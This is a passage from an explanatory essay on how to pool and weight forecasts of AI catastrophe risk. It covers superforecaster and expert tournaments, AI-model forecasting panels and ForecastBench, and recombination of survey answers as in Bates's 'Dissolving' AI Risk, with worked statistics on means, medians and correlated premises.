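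Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They think people may look for confirming evidence when any embarrassing feedback on their accuracy is decades away. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

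The two groups may have kept disagreeing simply because they exchanged little evidence. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question in the meantime, and another doubted that written comment threads suited such a complex subject. If little evidence was exchanged, we can infer less from the remaining disagreement about how each group reasons.

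The organisers couldn't score forecasts for 2050 or 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. Those who did this best gave lower risks. Among the top fifth, the median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 1.82% for superforecasters and 3% for experts. Weighting people by reciprocal score would therefore lower the experts' estimate from 12% to about 3%.

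The case for giving some experts more weight is weak. Only five experts were in the top fifth. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, while the two groups predicted experts' answers about equally well. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another. It isn't obvious that knowing their friends' opinions makes them better at forecasting about 2100.

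Dropout from the tournament is also a problem for the experts' estimates. Commenters on the institute's announcement cite dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. They also quote the tournament report's estimate that 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on risks from AI. One commenter suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which might raise their estimates regardless of their expertise.

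### Who foresaw the progress in AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI progress that actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
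| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were much further off. If the analyst treats the groups as rival theories, Bayes' rule gives each one weight in proportion to the probability it assigned to what happened. When the analyst multiplies each group's four probabilities together, the results are 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. This ratio overstates the evidence, because all four results depended on how quickly the same kind of AI improved. If the four results together provide about as much evidence as one question, the ratio is roughly 2.5, and the experts' weight rises from 50% to 72%.

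The pooled probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 then rises from 7.1% to 9.2%. Even a ratio of 65 would raise it only to just under 12%, the experts' own median. Giving the experts more weight can therefore raise the equal-weight estimate by a factor of 1.7 at most, while giving the superforecasters all the weight would cut it to 2.13%, less than a third of the equal-weight estimate.

It is harder to decide whether to reweight at all. Across all 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI but made larger errors on climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast change in their own fields,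 and AI happened to change fast. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks.

These comparisons also have limits. Simple rules that assumed no change, or extended the current trend, beat the individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Forecasters could score well on such questions by expecting little to change, so their scores can't show how well they would recognise a rare, large change.

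The best argument against moving much weight is that being right about the speed of AI progress settles only part of the disagreement. After the tournament, some participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AI that can cheaply replace human labour, or is about as transformative) arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The assumption removes any disagreement about whether such AI arrives by 2070, but it narrows the gap between the medians only from about ninefold to sixfold. Most of the disagreement is about what advanced AI would do, and scores on mathematics benchmarks provide little evidence about that.

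Still, superforecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress in later forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are among the most famous open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September.

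A repeated error in one direction is much stronger evidence than four related results from one tournament. It justifies giving superforecasters less weight on when AI will reach a given level of ability, or shifting their dates earlier before pooling, but it doesn't justify discounting their view that humanity would probably survive such systems.

### AIRO, a panel of AI models

In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a panel made up entirely of AI models. It consists of the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability, with at most one model from each family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model runs its own web searches, reads sources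 and submits probabilities with a short rationale every week.

The headline figure is the unweighted median of the four forecasts. The median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 figure is three times the median forecast of LEAP's human experts on a similar question. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in its launch post that individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

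These numbers are enough to calculate other pools. A median of 6% means the middle two forecasts add up to 12%, so all four add up to 21% and their arithmetic mean is about 5.3%. The geometric mean of odds is about 4.5%, whatever the exact values of the middle two. Weights also matter less here than in the four-expert example. The arithmetic mean is 4.5% if Opus 5 counts double and 5.7% if GPT-6 Astra does.

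AIRO also produces conditional forecasts. Each model predicts the highest score that any AI will have on the Epoch index six months later, and estimates the risk if the score turns out higher or lower than expected. In September the median prediction for March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, meaning faster progress than its median forecast, the ensemble's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

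These conditional figures deserve less trust than the headline figure. Alexander reports that when the institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. Experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the models still fell short of top superforecasters on such questions. Even a perfect conditional forecast would not isolate the effect of faster progress, because a high score might also be a sign of fiercer competition between companies, which could raise the risk in other ways.

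### Parity on ForecastBench

The argument for giving any weight to AI forecasters rests largely on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of how well AI systems predict real events. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger still found superforecasters modestly ahead of the best model. By July 2026 the gap had likely closed, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

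The institute tested whether each leading system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-values, which measure how surprising the results would be if accuracy were equal, were 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. None is low enough to reject equal accuracy, but that doesn't prove it, because a test with too little data would also fail to reject it. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. On questions about data series such as share prices, 17 systems were ahead of the superforecasters in preliminary results.

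Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how the same people would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the forecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the institute also says that its estimates grow less reliable with time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

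Another objection is that the systems may copy market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for some questions, and an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for the large number of tests. This makes a high rank on market questions weaker evidence of independent judgement, but it doesn't show that humans are better, because the superforecasters' median didn't beat the price either.

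The parity result has two further limits when applied to catastrophe risk. First, the top-scoring system was Cassi's, a pipeline that searches for information and combines several models, whereas AIRO uses general-purpose models with its own research tools. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems, so this gap may not last. Second, neither AI systems nor people have a track record on global catastrophes, and the lack of resolved questions about them will persist. Good forecasts of share prices and elections are only some evidence of general skill at weighing information. Forecasts of AI progress do have a track record, and there AI forecasters have made the same mistake as superforecasters.

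### Counting AI models as experts

An analyst can still include AI models on the panel, but has to decide how much weight to give them. Their agreement with one another is a poor guide. In Kauk's survey of 241 models, the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, and human researchers' answers to the same question had a standard deviation five times that of the models. The models could agree because they share training data, even if they are wrong, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. AIRO's models also search the web, where they can find LEAP's medians and AIRO's own earlier results.

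Weighting models by ability doesn't solve this. Kauk estimates that a typical model's answer is 7.0% among the cheapest models and 13.2% among the most expensive, which are usually more capable. Favouring capable models would therefore raise the estimate. Their higher answers may reflect a better understanding of the danger or more of what worried people have written about it, and the survey doesn't show which.

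The number of AI members matters as much as their ability. Suppose four models each give 6%, and the analyst adds them to the four-expert example as full members. The arithmetic mean falls from 15.4% to 10.7%, and the geometric mean of odds rises from 2.9% to 4.2%. If the four models share the weight of one human expert, the results are 13.5% and 3.3%. Adding more models that give the same answer would move both averages closer to 6%, at almost no cost and perhaps with no new evidence, so the analyst should fix the models' combined weight before querying them.

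## Carrying disagreement through a chain of premises

An analyst who knows each expert's answer to each premise can combine the answers to each premise separately and then multiply, instead of starting from the experts' overall probabilities. This can change the result several-fold even when the pooling rule stays the same. The best-known method of this kind is recombination, which comes from a paper about extraterrestrial life. The analyst takes each premise's probability from a randomly chosen expert, multiplies these probabilities, and repeats the draw many times to get a distribution of risk estimates instead of one figure.

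### Seven factors and an empty galaxy

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked some colleagues where everybody was. The galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of a civilisation around each one should produce plenty of neighbours, yet astronomers have found none. Researchers usually put numbers on this puzzle with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors:

- the number of stars that form each year
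- the fraction of stars that have planets
- the number of habitable planets around each of those stars
- the fraction of habitable planets on which life appears
- the fraction of those on which life becomes intelligent
- the fraction of intelligent civilisations that humans could detect
- the number of years for which such a civilisation stays detectable

The product, N, is the expected number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) report in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that published estimates of N range from 0.0003 to 100 million, with 64% above 100. If N is 100, the chance of an empty galaxy is about e^−100, which is less than one in 10^43, so our failure to detect anyone looks like a paradox.

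Sandberg and colleagues blame the habit of multiplying best guesses as if each were certain. In their toy example, the probability of a civilisation at any one star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the nine midpoints of 0.1 gives one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain 100 civilisations. When they drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time. The mean of N, the expected number of civilisations for a given draw, is still 100, but its median is only about 9, and N is below 1 in roughly a quarter of the draws.

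To apply the idea to the real literature, they needed a range for each factor, and they used the researchers' disagreement to supply it:

1. For each factor, list every estimate that anyone has published.
2. Pick one estimate at random from each list, independently of the other picks.
3. Multiply the picks.
4. Repeat this many times and look at the distribution of the products.

They call each product a synthetic point estimate because it mixes numbers from different people and may match nobody's actual view. In a second version, they drew each factor from a range they themselves judged realistic. Their range for the origin of life had a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

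| | Published estimates, recombined | Ranges chosen by Sandberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of N | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median of N | 100 | 0.32 |
| Probability that N is below 1 | 30% | 52% |
| Probability that N is below one in 10 billion | 10% | 38% |

In the last row N is so low that humanity is probably alone in the observable universe, not just in the galaxy.

The mean number of alien civilisations can be in the tens of millions even when there is a large chance of none, because nearly all of the mean comes from a minority of draws in which most factors are high. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) illustrates this with a coin toss in which God makes 10 billion civilisations on heads and none on tails. The expected number is 5 billion, but an empty sky has a 50% chance and shouldn't surprise anyone.

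### The 64 combinations

In the four-expert example, four answers to each of three premises give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely combinations, few enough to list in full instead of sampling at random. Only four of them match a single expert's view, including the lowest, 0.05% (Expert 4), and the highest, 50.4% (Expert 1). The rest mix experts' answers. For example, taking the hazard and damage probabilities from Expert 1 and the safeguards probability from Expert 4 gives 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 3.2%.

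The mean of the 64 products is 7.4% and the median is 2.8%. Forty-six of the products are below the mean, and the eight highest account for more than half of the sum of all 64.

The analyst could also pool the answers to each premise first. The geometric mean of odds is 75.2% for the hazard, 30.2% for the safeguards and 17.9% for the damage, and multiplying these gives 4.1%. The same twelve answers have now produced six different estimates:

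| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the experts' own totals | 15.4% |
| Arithmetic mean of the 64 combinations | 7.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds for each premise, then multiplied | 4.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds of the experts' own totals | 2.9% |
| Median of the 64 combinations | 2.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds of the 64 combinations | 2.6% |

Recombination halves the arithmetic mean, because a random draw rarely puts Expert 1's three high answers together. Recombining is correct only if an expert's answer to one premise doesn't help predict the same expert's answer to the next. The geometric mean of odds falls only slightly, from 2.9% to 2.6%. The geometric mean of the plain probabilities is 2.4% for both the four totals and the 64 combinations, because each expert's answers carry equal weight in both calculations.

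### Why spread lowers the median but not the mean

For independent draws X, Y and Z from the three lists of answers,

mean of (X × Y × Z) = mean of X × mean of Y × mean of Z

In the example, the means are 0.725, 0.3625 and 0.28, and their product is the 7.4% already found. An analyst who wants only the mean therefore doesn't need a simulation. The equation also shows that disagreement about a premise has no effect on the mean. If all four experts had said 36.25% for the safeguards, instead of giving answers from 5% to 80%, the mean of the products would still be 7.4%.

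The median and the geometric mean do respond to disagreement. Suppose a chain has two premises and every expert gives each of them 50%. The product is 25%. If instead half the experts say 90% and half say 10% for each premise, the four possible products are 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. Their mean is still 25%, but their median is 9%.

A draw of 90% is only 1.8 times the average answer of 50%, while a draw of 10% is a fifth of it, so a high draw and a low draw don't cancel when they are multiplied. Later premises can't make up for a low draw either, because multiplying by a probability of at most 100% never raises the product.

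The gap widens with every premise that the analyst adds. If half the answers to each one are 90% and half are 10%, the results are as follows:

| Number of premises | Mean of the products | Geometric mean of the products | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 25% | 9% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 2.7% | 4.6 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 0.07% | 21 |

Six premises again give 64 possible combinations, and the one in which all six draws are 90% accounts for more than half of the mean.

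A rough formula gives the size of the gap for other cases. Suppose that the natural logarithms of the answers to each of n premises follow a bell curve with standard deviation s (statisticians call such answers lognormal). The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and for independent draws the variances add up too, so the logarithm of the product follows a bell curve with variance n × s². A standard property of lognormal quantities then gives

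mean / median = exp(n s² / 2)

For six premises and s = 0.8, the mean product is exp(1.92), or about 6.8, times the median, even though an s of 0.8 is mild disagreement by the standards of catastrophe forecasts. At that s, about two thirds of the answers to a premise lie within a factor of 2.2 of the median answer.

The formula can exaggerate the gap between the mean and the median because it assumes lognormal answers, which can exceed 100%. In the four-expert example, using each premise's own spread, it gives a mean 4.2 times the median, while the actual ratio is 2.6.

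### A survey with Carlsmith's structure

In 2022 Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, applied recombination to AI in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. He entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker, which invited people to challenge its views. The fund put the probability of catastrophe at 15% if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), and had said that an estimate of 3%, for example, would change its priorities.

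Bates searched two online forums for models of AI risk that laid out separate steps and gave a probability for each. The search found Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it, which gave new probabilities for the same steps. Bates then surveyed readers of forums where people discuss AI risk. Of the 42 who replied, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert.

The questions followed Carlsmith's premises, with some changes to fit the contest. Respondents assumed that someone invents AGI, without Carlsmith's deadline of 2070. Bates also added a premise to exclude cases where a person deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic.

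| Premise, given those above it | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI meets situations that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
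| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Average answer to a single question about the whole risk | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The averages are geometric means of odds, so Bates had to replace answers of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99%, assuming that the respondents had meant "almost certain". Bates admits in the essay that this oddly treats a person who answered 99.9% as more certain than one who answered 100%.

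Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each with one randomly chosen answer per question. Calculating every combination was impractical because 42 answers to each of six questions give about 5.5 billion of them. The mean of the simulated risks was about 9.7%, and their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, which Bates used as the headline figure. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more.

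The essay attributes the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% to taking uncertainty about the inputs seriously, but this explanation is incomplete because the two figures also differ in where the averaging happens. A reader pointed out that the simulated mean should equal the product of the six arithmetic means. Bates calculated that product as 9.74%, compared with 9.65% from the simulation. (The small difference is probably because some respondents skipped questions.) The step from 18.7% to 9.7% therefore comes from replacing the geometric mean of odds with the arithmetic mean for each premise, and not from uncertainty, which doesn't lower the mean.

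The geometric mean of odds gives the highest of the three figures if the analyst applies it before multiplying and the lowest if the analyst applies it afterwards. For example, the arithmetic mean of 99.9% and 10% is 55%, but their geometric mean of odds is 91%, because near-certainty outweighs moderate doubt on the odds scale. When answers are multiplied instead, a draw of 99.9% leaves the product almost unchanged, while a draw of 10% cuts it to a tenth. Many of the survey's answers were close to 100%, so they greatly raised the pooled probability of each premise but could not offset a very low answer in the same simulation.

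Such simulations are common even when low answers are rare. If a tenth of the answers to each of six questions are below 10%, drawing one answer per question gives a 47% chance of including at least one below 10%, and the product is then below 10% whatever the other five are.

### Repeating the analysis with other inputs

Bates had planned two checks in advance. The first used only the 14 self-described experts. The second used the estimates of Carlsmith and his reviewers, but took the invention of AGI as certain and multiplied all the other odds by 1.5. Bates concedes that the only justification for this factor is that it brings the overall risk up to the Future Fund's 15%. In both checks, between 35% and 40% of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, compared with about half in the main analysis. The geometric mean of odds was higher than in the main analysis in both checks, and highest for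 the experts.

The original, unadjusted estimates of Carlsmith and his reviewers also gave many more low results than high ones, so the lopsided shape doesn't come from the wording of Bates's survey, which had some ambiguous questions. To test a panel that nearly agrees, Bates varied each of Carlsmith's own numbers by no more than 1%. The lopsidedness disappeared and the result was close to Carlsmith's original estimate, as the algebra predicts.

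As another check, Bates shortened the chain to four premises by merging steps that someone might take for granted, such as that permanent disempowerment of humanity is an existential catastrophe, or that any AGI in use will eventually get the power to do damage. Results around one in a million, which need several low draws in a row, disappeared, and low-risk simulations became somewhat less common. The geometric mean of odds hardly changed, since one low answer out of four is still enough to make the product small.

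These checks are good evidence that recombining answers to a chain like Carlsmith's gives a lopsided distribution, but that was expected, because it follows mathematically from independent draws and wide disagreement. They are weaker evidence about AI, because all of the inputs come from people interested enough in AI risk to read the forums or review Carlsmith's report, and every check draws the answers independently. Bates calls the method very brittle if the premises are correlated, and Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that the relationships between the layers of a similar model make its total risk higher than it first appears.

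### 9.7% or 1.6%

Even for someone who fully accepts the 5,000 simulations, the headline estimate depends on which average is used. The arithmetic mean of the simulated risks is about a third below the Future Fund's 15%, while the geometric mean of odds is about a ninth of it, so most of the gap between the lower estimate and the fund's figure comes from the choice of average.

Bates resubmitted the essay in 2023 to a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that has since become Coefficient Giving. It won one of two $25,000 third prizes from a field of 135 submissions (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Schukraft cautioned that the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning essays, and told a reader who asked about their influence that, taken together, they hadn't changed the judges' views very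 much.

Several people objected to the essay's headline figure in the comments on Schukraft's announcement. Zach Stein-Perlman called the geometric mean of odds irrelevant here and said the figure should have been 9.7%. Ted Sanders, who had also entered the contest, explained why the argument about aliens doesn't transfer to AI. The expected number of civilisations can be high even when the probability that there are none is also high. In the AI case, the quantity being averaged is already the probability of a catastrophe, so there is no second quantity that the mean could obscure.

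The Fermi paper supports Sanders on this point. Sandberg and colleagues find the probability of an empty galaxy by taking the ordinary average of e^−N, the chance of emptiness for a given N, over all the values N might have. (They then report the share of draws with N below 1, which differs from this average by about one percentage point.) The equivalent step for AI is to take the ordinary average of the simulated probabilities, which gives 9.7%.

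Sanders also suspected a sleight of hand, since splitting a probability into several probabilities and taking their geometric mean gives a lower number without any new information. An example from another reader of the essay, about drawing a dangerous ball from one of several urns, makes it possible to measure this effect. The overall chance of a dangerous ball is 10% in every row:

| Description of the same 10% chance | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
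|---|---|---|
| One urn with a 10% risk | 10% | 10% |
| Equal chances of an urn with a 1% risk and one with a 19% risk | 10% | 4.6% |
| A 90% chance of an urn with a 0.1% risk and a 10% chance of one with a 99.1% risk | 10% | 0.3% |

Someone who must draw one ball and can't find out which urn it comes from faces the same danger in all three cases. Sanders softened the criticism after rereading the essay, because the respondents' answers determine how the probability is split, so Bates couldn't adjust the split to get a low number. This clears Bates of manipulation, but it doesn't justify using the geometric mean to summarise such a split.

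The essay's interpretation of the simulations also supports 9.7%. Bates treats each simulation as a world that people might be living in, and concludes that they more likely than not live in one where the risk is below 3%. If the simulations are possible worlds, each equally likely to be the real one, the law of total probability requires the arithmetic mean of their risks. Treating them instead as noisy readings of a single true risk would better justify the geometric mean of odds, but then the share of simulations below 3% would no longer be the probability of living in a low-risk world. The essay's claim about low-risk worlds and its 1.6% estimate therefore depend on different interpretations of the simulations.

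Bates replied to early critics that the geometric mean of odds is a sensible default for pooling forecasts, but called this a weak preference and said there was also a reasonable case for the arithmetic mean. Sevilla, who recommends that default, defended it again in the 2023 discussion, citing its record on resolved questions, and thought the assumption of independence was the more serious fault. However, that record comes from forecasts that people actually made, so it is limited evidence about how to pool 5,000 artificial combinations that almost nobody believes.

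The 1.6% is also fragile. When Bates, at a reader's suggestion, dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%. Bates also acknowledged that almost every respondent had put the overall risk above 1.6%. A summary of a group's opinion needs a strong justification if it is lower than nearly every member's estimate. The essay's justification is that people can't reliably multiply uncertain probabilities in their heads. This is plausible for some respondents, but there is little sign of such mistakes in the survey, because the average answer to the direct question, 23.2%, was close to the product of the average answers to the separate questions.

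### What the distribution is good for

Bates cared more about the distribution than about any average of it. The essay compares planning for the average risk to running a clothes shop that stocks trousers with 1.97 legs because that is the average number of legs per customer. In a later comment, Bates gave the more practical example of a house buyer who hears that houses in the area have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then mentions that one bad electrician wired some of them, and that those houses have a 50% risk while the others have 1%. The buyer should now find out who did the wiring before spending anything on insurance. If it was the bad electrician, it makes sense to rewire the house or sell it. Otherwise, ordinary precautions are enough.

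The example works because the buyer can learn which kind of house it is. A buyer who couldn't find out would face a 10% risk, as with the urns. A spread of simulated AI risks is useful in the same way if it reflects questions that research could help settle, such as whether people could contain an AGI that was trying to gain power. It is less useful if it reflects different readings of an ambiguous question, and Bates reports that respondents understood "alignment" differently.

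Recombination also leaves out part of the uncertainty, because it uses one number per person and premise. Some of Bates's respondents said that their real view had two peaks, which the form didn't let them enter. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) explains how a single number can also hide how little an expert knows. An expert who gives 25% may have solid evidence and be 25% certain of a catastrophe and 75% certain that there won't be one. Another may be 0.1% certain of a catastrophe, 0.3% certain that there won't be one, and ignorant about the remaining 99.6%, and still arrive at 25% from the one-to-three ratio of the little evidence there is. Lohn would therefore ask experts separately about the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe and the strength of the evidence against one. Recombination would treat both experts' 25% the same way, and if everyone on a panel gave that answer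 out of near-total ignorance, the result would show no uncertainty.

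## Correlated answers and correlated premises

In the four-expert example, recombination cuts the arithmetic mean from 15.4% to 7.4% because it ignores the fact that Expert 1 is the most worried about every premise and Expert 4 the least. Whether an analyst should ignore this depends on why the answers move together. Dependence can arise in three places, and each affects a different choice:

| What is correlated | Example | Choice it affects |
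|---|---|---|
| One expert's answers to different premises | Expert 1 gives the highest probability every time | Whether to multiply before pooling or pool before multiplying |
| The premises themselves | Whatever breaks the safeguards also makes the damage worse | How to word the questions, and which numbers to multiply |
| Different experts' errors | The whole panel has read the same papers | How to weight the experts, and how much a large panel is worth |

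### What covariance adds to a chain

Let X be an expert's answer to one premise and Y the same expert's answer to another, and let E stand for the average over the panel. Each answer is the panel's average plus that expert's deviation from it, so X = E[X] + a and Y = E[Y] + b. Multiplying the two gives

XY = E[X] E[Y] + E[X] b + E[Y] a + ab

The two middle terms disappear when the analyst averages over the panel, because deviations from an average sum to zero. This leaves

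E[XY] = E[X] E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), is the average of ab. It is positive when people who are above average on one premise tend to be above average on the other.

In the example, the average answers for the safeguards and the damage are 36.25% and 28%, and their product is 10.2%. The experts' own products for these two premises are 56%, 12%, 2% and 0.1%, with an average of 17.5%. The difference is the covariance. Applying the formula again to bring in the hazard accounts for the whole gap:

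| | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Product of the three averages | 7.4% |
| With the covariance between safeguards and damage | 12.7% |
| With the covariance between the hazard and the other two | 15.4% |

Two thirds of the gap comes from the safeguards and the damage, where the experts disagree most. The hazard adds less because the experts' answers on it all lie between 50% and 90%.

The covariance can also be negative. If the experts had given the same damage probabilities in reverse order, with 2% from Expert 1 and 70% from Expert 4, the average for each premise would be unchanged and the product of the averages would still be 7.4%. But the mean of the experts' own totals would be 2.6%. Swapping answers to the same premise between experts can't raise that mean above the 15.4% from their actual answers, which rank the experts in the same order on every premise.

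An analyst can still get 15.4% by pooling one premise at a time, but must update the experts' weights between premises. Suppose the four experts represent rival theories, one of which is right. If the hazard arises, that is evidence for the experts who expected it, so Expert 1's weight rises from 25% to 31%. If the safeguards then fail, it rises to 60%. With these weights, the pooled answers are 72.5%, 41.6% and 51.0%, which multiply to 15.4%. Multiplying the plain averages leaves out the evidence that the first two premises, if true, provide about which expert is right.

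### Aida and Bjorn

A reader of Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* objected to its use of recombination with a more extreme example. Aida gives each of six steps a probability of 10%, and Bjorn gives each of them 99%. Aida's total is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%. The reader contrasted an estimate of 47%, from averaging the two totals, with one of 0.4%, from taking "the geometric mean" or splitting the risk into stages. But the geometric mean and the split into stages are separate operations, and there are four ways to combine them:

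| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each person's answers, then pool the totals | 47% | 0.4% |
| Pool the answers to each step, then multiply | 2.6% | 21% |

Splitting a risk into stages can lower or raise the estimate, depending on how the answers are averaged. Pooling each step separately lowers the estimate from 47% to 2.6% with arithmetic means, because it drops the covariance between steps, but raises it about fiftyfold with geometric means of odds. As in Bates's survey, near-certain answers have the most influence on the pooled answer for a single step, which is 77%, while very low answers have the most influence on the pooled total.

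Bates recombined the answers and then took the geometric mean of odds of the results, which differs slightly from each of these four. For Aida and Bjorn, this gives 0.1%. Of the 64 possible combinations, 50 take between two and four steps from each person, and only two match what either of them believes. A typical combination takes three steps from each and has a risk of about one in a thousand, although Aida thinks the risk is a thousand times lower and Bjorn thinks catastrophe is nearly certain.

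The reader mainly argued that such a large, consistent difference probably comes from different models of the world, not from six unrelated disagreements. If Bjorn is wrong about the first step, people should trust Bjorn less on the other five. The reader did not go as far as endorsing 47%. Bates thought 0.4% was the better summary, since using 47% means treating Aida's one in a million as if it were about 1%. That is true, and it would matter if Aida's number rested on strong evidence. But for someone who thinks either Aida or Bjorn has the right model, and can't tell which, the risk is 47%.

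### The test on Bates's survey

Another reader suggested a simple check. If people's answers to the six questions in Bates's survey were unrelated, multiplying each respondent's own answers should give about the same distribution as recombining them. Bates did the multiplication:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own product | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Recombined answers | 9.65% | 1.6% |

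Some respondents skipped questions, so the two rows wouldn't match exactly even without correlation. But the gap in the arithmetic mean is large, and keeping each person's answers together raises that mean above the 15% risk that the essay challenged. Sevilla would have pooled each respondent's total with the geometric mean of odds, which gives 2.3%. Keeping the answers together changes the geometric estimate by less than half, so the choice between the two means still has a far larger effect.

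Bates judged that correlation might be lowering the result by about 50%, which was too much to ignore but not enough to invalidate the method. Bates also calculated the correlations between answers to different questions and found more than chance would produce, but mostly in pairs that involved the difficulty of alignment. A reader objected that the calculation should use the logarithms of the answers, because the model multiplies the answers together. The objection is fair, because the difference between 1% and 0.1% changes a product tenfold but barely affects an ordinary correlation.

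The very low answers show the clustering more directly. According to Bates, five of the 42 respondents gave exactly one probability below 10%, two gave two, two gave three and one gave four, so 19 low answers came from only ten people. If these answers had been scattered at random over the survey, about 16 people would have given at least one, and the expected number giving three or more would have been 0.3, whereas three people actually did. Because recombination scatters the low answers, about 38% of recombined chains contain at least one, compared with only 24% of respondents who gave one.

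But keeping each respondent's answers together doesn't make them consistent. When respondents were asked directly for the overall risk, the geometric mean of their odds was equivalent to 23.2%, ten times the 2.3% implied by their six answers. The essay instead compares 23.2% with 18.7%, the product of the pooled answers, which hides this discrepancy. Part of the discrepancy may come from a few people with extremely low products, because six low answers multiply to far less than anyone would give for the overall risk. The rest suggests that many respondents either didn't assume the earlier premises when answering the later ones or didn't realize how small the product of six probabilities can be.

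### A common cause or a general mood

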